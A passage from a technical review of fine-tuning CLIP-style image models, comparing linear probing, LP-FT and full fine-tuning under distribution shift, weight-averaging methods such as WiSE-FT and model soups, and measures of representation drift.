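| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | CLIP | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet Sketch | CLIP | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2 | CLIP | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | MoCo | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | MoCo | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | MoCo | 82.4 | 85.1 |
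| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| FMoW, North America → Africa and Europe | MoCo | 32.0 | 36.6 |

Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on in-distribution data, compared with 82.9% for linear probing, but only 59.3% on out-of-distribution data, compared with 66.2% for probing. Fine-tuning did better on two of the out-of-distribution test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Both were designed to reproduce the original data, so these results are consistent with the theory, which assumes a large shift.

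Most of the average gap comes from CLIP. Probing beats fine-tuning by about 13 points on average across the five CLIP tests, and by about one point across the five MoCo tests. The DomainNet result is the most extreme. Fine-tuning did worse than probing there even on ID sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the small training set, about 20,000 images, is the reason.

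LP-FT had the highest average accuracy, with 85.7% on ID data and 68.9% on OOD data. Its largest gains over probing came on the two CIFAR-10 shifts, where it reached 90.7% on STL and 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1. On Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, it beat the probe's OOD accuracy by one point or less, so its benefit there was mainly higher ID accuracy.

When the team repeated Living-17 with CLIP encoders, LP-FT came slightly behind the probe on OOD data.

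| CLIP encoder, Living-17 | Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 94.7 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 94.7 | 67.3 |
| ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 95.6 | 77.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 97.5 | 87.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Full fine-tuning | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LP-FT | 98.0 | 86.1 |

### Is distortion the cause?

The theory predicts that stopping fine-tuning earlier would not improve OOD accuracy enough, as it might if overfitting were the only problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing each method's settings, and the stopping point for fine-tuning, on the OOD data themselves, an advantage no real user would have. OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing. The order changed only on FMoW, where fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%.

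They also measured the average distance between an image's features before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved features by 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, compared with 0.0011 and 0.0009 for LP-FT. ID features moved more than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW.

On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the OOD features less than the ID features, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small. The OOD features moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear model, features at right angles to the training data do not move at all. Pictures of polar bears evidently share most of their directions with pictures of black bears. Features moved much less under LP-FT, which is stronger evidence that a bad starting head causes large feature changes.

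The theory also assumes that the pretrained features are good. With an older MoCo encoder, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning on Living-17 beat linear probing both in distribution (96% against 92%) and out of distribution (71% against 66%).

Earlier experiments by Andreassen and colleagues suggest that robustness can disappear even when the features are not distorted. Effective robustness declined late in fine-tuning whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, and training only the last layer cannot change the features. They also tried to prevent the decline by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 then kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the mixing, but it did not keep more of its effective robustness. Reusing the pretrained head, with CIFAR-10 classes matched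 to ImageNet classes, did not help either.

These attempted remedies are a weak test of the theory because their OOD set was CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small and Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning outperformed probing. The last-layer result is harder to dismiss. Even when the encoder stays frozen, a head fitted to one domain can rely on features that are useful only in that domain.

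### Starting from CLIP's text classifier

Fine-tuning CLIP can start from its text-based zero-shot classifier instead of a random head, as Kumar and colleagues suggested. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) compared fine-tuning from a head of zeros, a linear-probed head and the text-based head, training separately on DomainNet photographs and ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy for ViT-B/16. The OOD column for the DomainNet runs averages over paintings, clipart, infographics and sketches, and the one for the ImageNet runs averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch.

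| Method | DomainNet photographs (ID) | Other DomainNet styles (OOD) | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet variants (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning from a probed head (LP-FT) | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning from the text-based head | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |

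The text-based head was the best starting point for OOD accuracy, consistent with the theory, but it recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On DomainNet, fine-tuning from a zero head lost 5.3 points compared with zero-shot CLIP, and the text-based head recovered 1.7 of them. On ImageNet, it recovered 1.5 of the 3.7 points lost. With the larger ViT-L/14, the gap between the two heads was smaller, at 1.1 points on DomainNet and 0.4 on ImageNet.

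The ImageNet average combines large gains on some test sets with large losses on others. Fine-tuning from the text-based head raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.1% to 72.6% but lowered it on ImageNet-A from 52.1% to 39.2%.

LP-FT did worst on OOD data, below even fine-tuning from zeros. The contrast with the ten-shift experiments probably comes from the probe, since starting from a probed head makes sense only if the probe works in the new domain. Kumar and colleagues adapted CLIP to sketches and tested it on photographs, clipart and paintings, where the probed head did well. Nam and colleagues adapted it to photographs and tested it on other styles. Their probe scored 10.8 points below zero-shot CLIP, and LP-FT started from that poor head.

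Kumar and colleagues did not report zero-shot accuracy for their CLIP tests, so their results show that probing did less harm than fine-tuning, but not whether probing did any harm. Their fine-tuning also did more harm than Nam and colleagues' did. On ImageNet-R, with the same ViT-B/16 encoder, their fine-tuned model scored 52.4% starting from a random head, while Nam and colleagues' model scored 64.2% starting from a head of zeros. The learning rates and other training settings also differed, and these can affect accuracy as much as the head's starting weights.

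Nam and colleagues also found that CLIP's features for shifted images moved at least as far as those for ID images, whereas the theory predicts that they move less. LP-FT reduced the movement but did not improve OOD accuracy. They suggest that the theory's assumptions that the network is linear and that OOD data lie at right angles to the training data both fail for CLIP.

### How imperfect features change the example

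Some of this behaviour can arise even in the linear model once the features are imperfect. In the worked example, the target weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the single training input is (1, 0). Suppose the pretrained features are instead (0.6, 0.8), and v starts at 1 as a stand-in for the text-based head. Before training, the model predicts 0.8 on the test input (0, 1), where the right answer is 0.6.

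| Method | Head v | First feature weight B₁ | Prediction on (0, 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 1 | 1.087 | 0.736 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 1.333 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| LP-FT | 1.333 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.47 |

The training label requires a larger output on (1, 0). Linear probing can increase that output only by changing the head, which is applied to every input, so the prediction on (0, 1) grows by the same factor. Fine-tuning makes part of the correction in B₁, which the test input does not use, so it distorts the test prediction less. LP-FT starts from a head that already fits the training example, and fine-tuning leaves that head unchanged.

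Nam and colleagues found roughly this order on DomainNet, with zero-shot CLIP best, fine-tuning next, and the probe and LP-FT well behind. The example cannot establish why CLIP behaves this way, because other imperfect features would produce other orders, but it does show that Theorem 3.5 depends heavily on near-perfect features. Letting the encoder change causes the harm when features are perfect, but can limit the harm when they are not.

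### Why a good head still moves the features

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to deep networks. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates training by assuming that the network's outputs respond linearly to small changes in its weights. Under this approximation, fine-tuning changes the features φ(x) of an input x by

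φ_FT(x) − φ₀(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate and V₀ is the initial head. The vector δᵢ is the prediction error on training example i, which is the correct label (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probabilities. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much a weight update that moves the features of xᵢ also moves those of x.

A good starting head makes δᵢ smaller but not zero. If zero-shot CLIP gives the right class a probability of 70%, the error for that class is 0.3. A random head with small weights, which spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, has an error of 0.999. Features should therefore move less when fine-tuning starts from the text-based head, but they still move, and zero-shot ViT-B/16 misclassifies almost a third of ImageNet images.

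The kernel also suggests why fine-tuning can change the features of shifted images. For a linear encoder, the kernel reduces to the dot product of the two inputs, which is zero when they are at right angles. Tomihari and Sato recover, as a special case, Kumar and colleagues' result that the features of such inputs do not change. In a deep network, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog pass through the same weights and probably activate many of the same neurons. An update for the photograph then also changes the sketch's features, though not necessarily in a useful way.

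A larger head also reduces how far the features must move to correct a given error, because doubling V₀ doubles the feature change in the formula but quadruples the effect of that change on the class scores. Probing tends to enlarge the head, which is another reason LP-FT moves features less. The approximation is limited because it holds the head at its starting value, so it wrongly predicts that the features won't change if the head starts at zero. Tomihari and Sato ran their experiments on language tasks, so applying their formula to CLIP is an extrapolation.

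### When the task needs a new feature

Probing cannot find a perfect head if the encoder lacks a feature the task requires. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied this case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, using a nonlinear network rather than a linear model like that of Kumar and colleagues. The correct output is a sum of m + 1 features. Pretraining has found m of them, and fine-tuning has to learn the last.

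In the correct solution, every feature has an output weight of 1. A probe gives the m known features different weights to compensate for the missing one. As fine-tuning learns the missing feature, those weights must move to 1. If all layers train at the same rate, the known features change too, so LP-FT only delays their distortion.

Boursier and Flammarion simulated this with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. They measured distortion by refitting the head after fine-tuning and testing how well the network still did its pretraining task. LP-FT did well at first, then got worse on test data, and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Probing preserved the known features but could not learn the new feature.

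Training the head much faster than the encoder solved both problems. The head stays close to its best value for the current features, so training changes the known features little. The unused neuron that will become the new feature starts out very small, and in the model small neurons change direction much faster than large ones. In the limit of an infinitely fast head and an infinitely small new neuron, only that neuron moves. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the number of examples needed then grows with the input dimension but not with the number of known features. The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal and that the input dimension is large compared with m².

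Real encoders are unlikely to separate old and new features so cleanly. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a MoCo encoder on Living-17 with a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the encoder, OOD accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, but LP-FT reached 82.6%. Living-17 consists of ImageNet animals, and the encoder had already trained on ImageNet images, so the task may have needed few new features. Wildlife-camera photographs, which zero-shot CLIP handles badly, are closer to the case that Boursier and Flammarion describe.

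*Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) fine-tuned CLIP with the contrastive loss from its pretraining, using text descriptions of the labels as captions, and consistently outperformed LP-FT. This method changes both the loss and the head, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived exact errors for a simpler kind of linear network and found four regimes, depending on the size of each layer's initial weights. Smaller initial weights in the early layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helped on tasks that need only some of them.

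*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) proposes that robust fine-tuning of image-and-text models requires controlling three quantities: the distance from the pretrained weights, how steeply the loss rises when the solution's weights change slightly (its sharpness), and the difference between the features of in-distribution and shifted data. A better starting head can reduce that distance by leaving less for the encoder to correct, but it does not directly control the other two quantities.

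## Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Starting fine-tuning with a good head limits how far CLIP's encoder moves, but accuracy on other domains still falls. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, recovers much of the lost accuracy after training by moving every weight part of the way back to its pretrained value.

### The algorithm

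The first step is ordinary full fine-tuning, starting from the text-based head. The second step averages the weights before and after:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ denotes the zero-shot CLIP weights, θ₁ denotes the fine-tuned weights, and the mixing coefficient α ranges from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fine-tuned). If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, its value at α = 0.5 is 0.25. The average includes the weights of both the encoder and the head.

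The result is a single network the same size as each of the two originals, so it takes no more compute to run. Trying a different α means averaging and testing again, but not retraining. The method needs a θ₀ that already works as a classifier for the task, which CLIP provides through its text-based head.

### Averaging two linear classifiers

The simplest case is a frozen encoder with a newly trained head. The encoder's output g(x) is then the same for both models, and only the head differs, W₀ before training and W₁ after:

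g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)·g(x)ᵀW₀ + α·g(x)ᵀW₁

Averaging the weights therefore gives exactly the same result as running both classifiers and averaging their class scores. Averaging scores is an old technique called ensembling, and it works best when the classifiers make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. The scores in this example are invented.

| Image | Zero-shot scores (lemon, banana) | Retrained scores (lemon, banana) | Average at α = 0.5 |
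|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a lemon | 5.0, 2.0 | 3.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 3.0 |
| Photo of a banana | 3.5, 3.0 | 1.0, 6.0 | 2.25, 4.5 |

The zero-shot classifier misclassifies the photo and the retrained one misclassifies the sketch. Their average classifies both correctly because, on each image, one classifier is wrong by a small margin and the other is right by a large one.

Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP when they trained only the head on ImageNet. They measured confidence as the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores. The retrained classifier had the larger gap on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP had the larger gap on the shifted data. When the two classifiers disagreed and the average matched one of them, it more often matched the retrained classifier on ImageNet and zero-shot CLIP on every variant except ImageNet-V2, which closely reproduces ImageNet.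 The size of the scores determines which classifier the average follows, with no separate step to detect which domain an image comes from.

### Averaging whole networks

For a whole network, the equation above no longer holds, and averaging can fail completely. For example, a network with two neurons can compute the absolute value of x as relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Its input weights are 1 and −1. A second network with weights −1 and 1 computes the same function with the neurons' roles swapped. The average of the two has weights 0 and 0, so it outputs zero for every input. The same thing happens with larger networks trained from different random starting points. Wortsman and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the average of two such networks is no more accurate than an untrained network.

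Fine-tuning starts from θ₀, so most neurons probably keep their roles. If it changed the weights in the example from 1 and −1 to 1.2 and −0.8, the average would be 1.1 and −0.9, which still gives roughly the absolute value. Researchers use the term linear mode connectivity for cases where error stays low along the straight line between two sets of weights. They had already observed it between two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. WiSE-FT relies on something similar between the starting point itself and one fine-tuned network. On ImageNet and its five variants, Wortsman and colleagues found that

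Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁)

for every α they tested. The right-hand side is the accuracy a user would get by picking one of the two models at random for each image, choosing the fine-tuned one with probability α. For CLIP ViT-L/14 at α = 0.5, that would be 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the variants. The averaged network reached 86.8% and 76.9%.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. If the network's output changes in proportion to the weights along the line from θ₀ to θ₁, then

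f(θ(α)) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)·f(θ₀) + α·f(θ₁)

and averaging weights is again the same as averaging scores. This is the approximation behind the neural tangent kernel, which Tomihari and Sato used to analyse feature changes. It is not exact for CLIP. In the experiments, averaging weights and averaging scores gave different results, although both improved robustness, and averaging scores took twice the computation. Wortsman and colleagues left the exact shape of the error surface between the two models as an open question.

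Feature distortion alone does not explain why averaging the weights would beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. In the previous section's example with imperfect features, the error on the test input was 0.20 without training and 0.27 after fine-tuning from v = 1. The average at α = 0.5 falls between them, with an error of 0.23. Moving back toward θ₀ undoes part of the distortion, but doing better than θ₀ requires the fine-tuned model to be right on some shifted images that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong.

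### Results on ImageNet and its variants

The main experiments used ViT-L/14@336, a version of CLIP's larger encoder that takes images 336 pixels wide. All figures are percentage accuracy.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear classifier, frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning | Linear classifier, averaged at α = 0.5 | Full fine-tuning, averaged at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
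| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

The linear classifier lost accuracy on four of the five variants even though its encoder was frozen. The loss was much larger on YTBB-Robust, a test made from video frames, where zero-shot CLIP scored 95.8% and a retrained linear classifier scored 66.5%. Both used the same encoder, so the new head caused the whole loss.

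The averaged network beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks on all five variants and on ImageNet itself. The improvement on ImageNet is surprising, because fine-tuning directly optimises accuracy on that kind of data and averaging moves the weights away from the fine-tuned solution. Averaging at α = 0.5 also beat standard fine-tuning on six other datasets, by 0.7 to 2.8 points, with the largest gain on a dataset of textures.

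Averaging only the head brought most of the benefit under shift, raising the frozen encoder's average from 72.6% to 75.9%, compared with 76.9% for averaging the whole network. At α = 0.7, the averaged head scored 85.0% on ImageNet, almost the same as the fully retrained head, and 75.4% under shift, 2.0 points above zero-shot CLIP. Anyone who trains a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features has a good reason to mix the text-based head back in, since this requires no further training and leaves the encoder unchanged. Full fine-tuning adds more on ImageNet than under shift. With the smaller ViT-B/16, averaging at α = 0.5 gave 78.2% on ImageNet and 61.0% under shift for the head alone, and 81.7% and 63.0% for the whole network.

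The method also works with little data. With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per ImageNet class, the averaged network scored 72.4% on ImageNet, 78.5% on ImageNet-R and 49.7% on ImageNet Sketch. CoOp, which trains only the prompt, scored 71.7%, 75.3% and 47.9%.

Some of the benefit does not depend on shared weights. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the output scores of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained separately. The EfficientNet alone reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. The combination reached 86.2% and 75.9%, better under shift than either model alone. The two models differ in training and architecture, so their weights cannot be interpolated, and the improvement must come from their different mistakes. Averaging weights gives a similar improvement but requires running only one network.

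### Choosing alpha

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a user knows nothing about the target domain. For their two main CLIP models, average accuracy across the five shifts at α = 0.5 was within half a point of the best. The gap could be larger on individual test sets. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 scored 52.2% at α = 0.5 but 54.6% at α = 0.25.

The best value follows a pattern across the other models they tested. BASIC and ALIGN are Google models similar to CLIP, and the ViT-H/14 was trained as an ordinary classifier on JFT, a collection of about 300 million labelled images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five ImageNet variants.

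| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α | Accuracy at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 0.10–0.20 | 85.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 0.35 | 77.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 0.40 | 63.5 |
| BASIC-M | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 0.45 | 77.4 |
| ALIGN | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 0.45–0.55 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 0.60–0.70 | 72.5 |

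The better the fine-tuned model does under shift compared with the zero-shot model, the higher the best α. BASIC-L, whose zero-shot accuracy is far ahead, does worse at α = 0.5 than with no fine-tuning. The same happened on YTBB-Robust, where an equal mixture of the two heads scored 89.7%, well above the retrained head but 6.1 points below zero-shot CLIP. In all of these cases, some α beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, but α = 0.5 does not always do so.

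Users often have no labelled images from the new domain, so they can't measure whether the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model is better there. Accuracy on the adaptation data is an unreliable guide to accuracy in the new domain. For ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% when α is between 0.60 and 0.70. In that range, accuracy under shift is between 74.9% and 76.0%, which is better than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models but below the best value of 77.4%. For BASIC-L, accuracy under shift falls from 84.4% to 79.6% between α = 0.35 and α = 0.85, while ImageNet accuracy stays at 87.8% or 87.9%, so an ImageNet validation set can't be used to choose between those models.

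The amount of adaptation data is a rough guide to choosing α. When the team trained only the head, on seven datasets, low values of α worked best with one image per class, and higher values worked better as the number of images grew. A few labelled images from the target domain would help more, since testing another α takes little compute. Without them, a value somewhat below 0.5 looks safer for a model with strong zero-shot accuracy, though ID accuracy would be slightly lower. For ViT-L/14, α = 0.4 matches full fine-tuning on ImageNet (86.2%) and beats it by 8.7 points under distribution shift.

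### Model soups and moving averages

WiSE-FT is one of several methods that average weights. A model soup, introduced in 2022, averages several models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. A moving average combines the weights from many steps of a single run. CLIPood, from 2023, uses a moving average that counts the beginning and end of training most heavily, so the pretrained weights keep a large share of the average.

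Moving averages of the weights are closely related to WiSE-FT. Suppose the running average μ starts at the pretrained weights θ₀ and each training step updates it to β·μ + (1 − β)·θₜ, where θₜ holds the current weights and β is slightly below 1. After T steps, the pretrained weights still have a share of β^T. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this is WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, applied to an average of the training steps rather than to the final weights. Ten epochs on ImageNet with batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps. Over that many steps, the pretrained weights keep only 8% with β = 0.9999 but 78% with β = 0.99999. The share is therefore very sensitive to β, whereas α sets it directly. In their comparison, varying β traced the same curve of ID against OOD accuracy as varying α. Training for less time, using a lower learning rate, or penalising distance from θ₀ gave models below that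 curve.

Soups leave the pretrained weights out of the average, and this seems to limit them. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, use an existing formula for the expected OOD error of an average of M models that come from the same training procedure:

error ≈ bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M

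plus a term that grows as the models' weights move apart. Bias is the error that all the models share on average, variance is how much one model's predictions change from run to run, and covariance is how far those changes go together. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6. Averaging five models then reduces this part of the error from 1 to 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, but it leaves the bias as it was. If training on photographs makes every run worse at sketches in the same way, a soup of those runs will be worse at sketches too. Zero-shot CLIP did not go through that training, so mixing it in can reduce the shared error. The formula itself does not cover that case, because it assumes that all the models come from the same procedure.

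Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared several of these methods with ViT-B/16. For DomainNet, they trained on one domain at a time and tested on the others. They also tested Mixout, which resets a random share of the weights to their pretrained values at each training step. Their own variant, GMixout, resets weights to a moving average and keeps the same random selection for many steps.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four ImageNet variants (%) | DomainNet, other domains (%) | iWildCam, familiar cameras (macro F1) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) |
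|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| Moving average | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| Soup of five models | 84.4 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
| CLIPood | not reported | not reported | 61.6 | 41.6 | 24.7 |
| Mixout | 82.7 | 54.4 | 67.3 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 |

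The soup beat full fine-tuning everywhere, but it took five training runs and was still 5.1 points below zero-shot CLIP on DomainNet. The moving average made almost no difference on ImageNet or DomainNet, probably because it stayed close to the final weights. Although its design favours the pretrained weights, CLIPood did no better than full fine-tuning on DomainNet and much worse on iWildCam. These results come from a rival method's paper, so they may understate what CLIPood could achieve with careful tuning.

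### When zero-shot CLIP is weak

Averaging in the pretrained weights makes obvious sense when zero-shot CLIP is good at the task. Zero-shot CLIP is not good at wildlife-camera photos, and there is conflicting evidence about whether averaging helps on them. Wortsman and colleagues found a clear benefit on iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset, and on FMoW, a satellite-image dataset.

| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | Full fine-tuning | Averaged at α = 0.5 |
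|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar cameras (macro F1) | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| FMoW, ID accuracy (%) | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, later images, worst region (%) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that the pretrained weights are a poor reference point for tasks that need large changes, such as iWildCam. In their experiments, Mixout lowered macro F1 on new cameras from 36.4 to 32.9. They also made GMixout's reference weights change more slowly, which kept those weights closer to the pretrained ones. As they slowed the change further, scores kept rising on DomainNet but eventually fell on iWildCam.

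Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Mixout pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values at every training step, which can stop the network from learning the task, whereas WiSE-FT averages the weights only after fine-tuning has finished. The encoders also differ. Wortsman and colleagues used ViT-L/14@336 with handwritten prompts for iWildCam, and both their zero-shot and fine-tuned scores were higher than those for ViT-B/16. The gain with the larger encoder may not carry over to the smaller one, whose pretrained weights are less accurate.

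Pretrained weights can still be useful when their zero-shot score is low. On new cameras, the averaged network scored 46.1, while the mean of the two original models' scores was 27.7. Part of zero-shot CLIP's weakness on this task comes from its classification head. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen ViT-B/16, macro F1 on new cameras rose from 12.7 to 24.7, so the encoder's features held information about the animals that classifying by species name had missed. Averaging could preserve these features while the fine-tuned head uses them, which would fit the numbers, but neither team tested this directly. On a task like this, α = 1 is a serious candidate, and it is worth checking the averaged model on a few labelled images from new cameras.

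### Unfamiliar birds and fashion search

Recent work has used weight averaging to recover abilities other than robustness to style. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model on CUB, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, using only the birds' names as text. They then tested whether the model could pick the right name for each photo in 348 classes that come from another bird dataset and do not appear in CUB.

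| α | Accuracy on the 200 CUB classes (%) | Accuracy on the 348 held-out classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the birds it trained on and lowered it by 11.4 points on the held-out birds. Averaging the weights at α = 0.5 recovered almost all of the loss and slightly improved accuracy on the training classes. When the training text also described each bird's appearance, held-out accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.0% after fine-tuning and rose to 82.0% after averaging. The lost knowledge could therefore still be recovered from the two sets of weights. The experiment used one pretrained model and one random seed, but a recovery of more than ten points is too large to dismiss as noise.

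Unlike the ImageNet variants, this test requires the model to classify held-out birds using new class names, so its text encoder must stay aligned with its image encoder. A new linear head for the 200 CUB classes could not predict any of the other 348.

In *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, Xue and Xu (2026) applied the method to a commercial search model that finds clothes from a written description. They started from SigLIP2, a later model of the same kind as CLIP, and fine-tuned all its weights with a penalty for changing the image vectors. They then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones at α = 0.4. The table gives recall within the first ten results, where higher is better.

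| Model | Own catalogue, long queries | Own catalogue, short queries | Fashion200k | H&M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, unchanged | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.261 | 0.120 |
| Fine-tuned with the penalty | 0.768 | 0.659 | 0.248 | 0.126 |
| Averaged at α = 0.4 | 0.795 | 0.738 | 0.286 | 0.136 |

The averaged model beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test, including the two public datasets not used in training. Xue and Xu also averaged checkpoints saved during training. The resulting model did well on their own catalogue but scored below the unchanged SigLIP2 on Fashion200k, much as the moving average failed to help on DomainNet.

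They chose α from ten values using the same benchmarks they report, and they argue that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That argument is reasonable for the comparison with the two parent models, since the gains are large and any α between 0.3 and 0.6 beat every baseline. The argument is less convincing for their lead over the strongest competing fashion model on Fashion200k, where they score 0.286 against 0.283. That lead also depends on new relevance labels that the company produced with a language model after finding that many of the original labels were wrong. Under the original labels, the competitor was ahead by 2.7 points.

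## Measuring and limiting drift during fine-tuning

Weight averaging pulls an encoder back towards its pretrained state after fine-tuning. Researchers can also track and limit how far the encoder moves during training. Representation drift is the difference between an encoder's features before and after adaptation. Measuring it doesn't require labels, so someone who fine-tunes CLIP on satellite images can check for drift without a test set from any other domain.

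### Three measures of drift

The simplest measure of drift is the relative distance between the weights before and after training, ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/‖θ₀‖, where θ₀ are the original weights and θ₁ the trained ones. It requires no images, but it treats all weights as equally important. Embedding drift is 1 − cos(z₀, z), where z₀ and z are the encoder's output vectors for the same image before and after training. It is 0 if the vector's direction has not changed and 1 if the two vectors are at right angles.

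Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let X hold the original features of n images, one row per image, and Y the features of the same images after adaptation, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

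where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from listing the dot product of every pair of images under each encoder. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of similarities. A value of 1 means that both encoders arrange the images in the same pattern. A value of 0 means that no feature of one encoder correlates with any feature of the other.

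In this invented example, the original encoder has one feature for the object and one for the style.

| Image | Original (object, style) | Style feature lost | Features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, photo | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Lemon, sketch | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Bus, photo | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Bus, sketch | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| CKA with the original | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
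| Mean embedding drift | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

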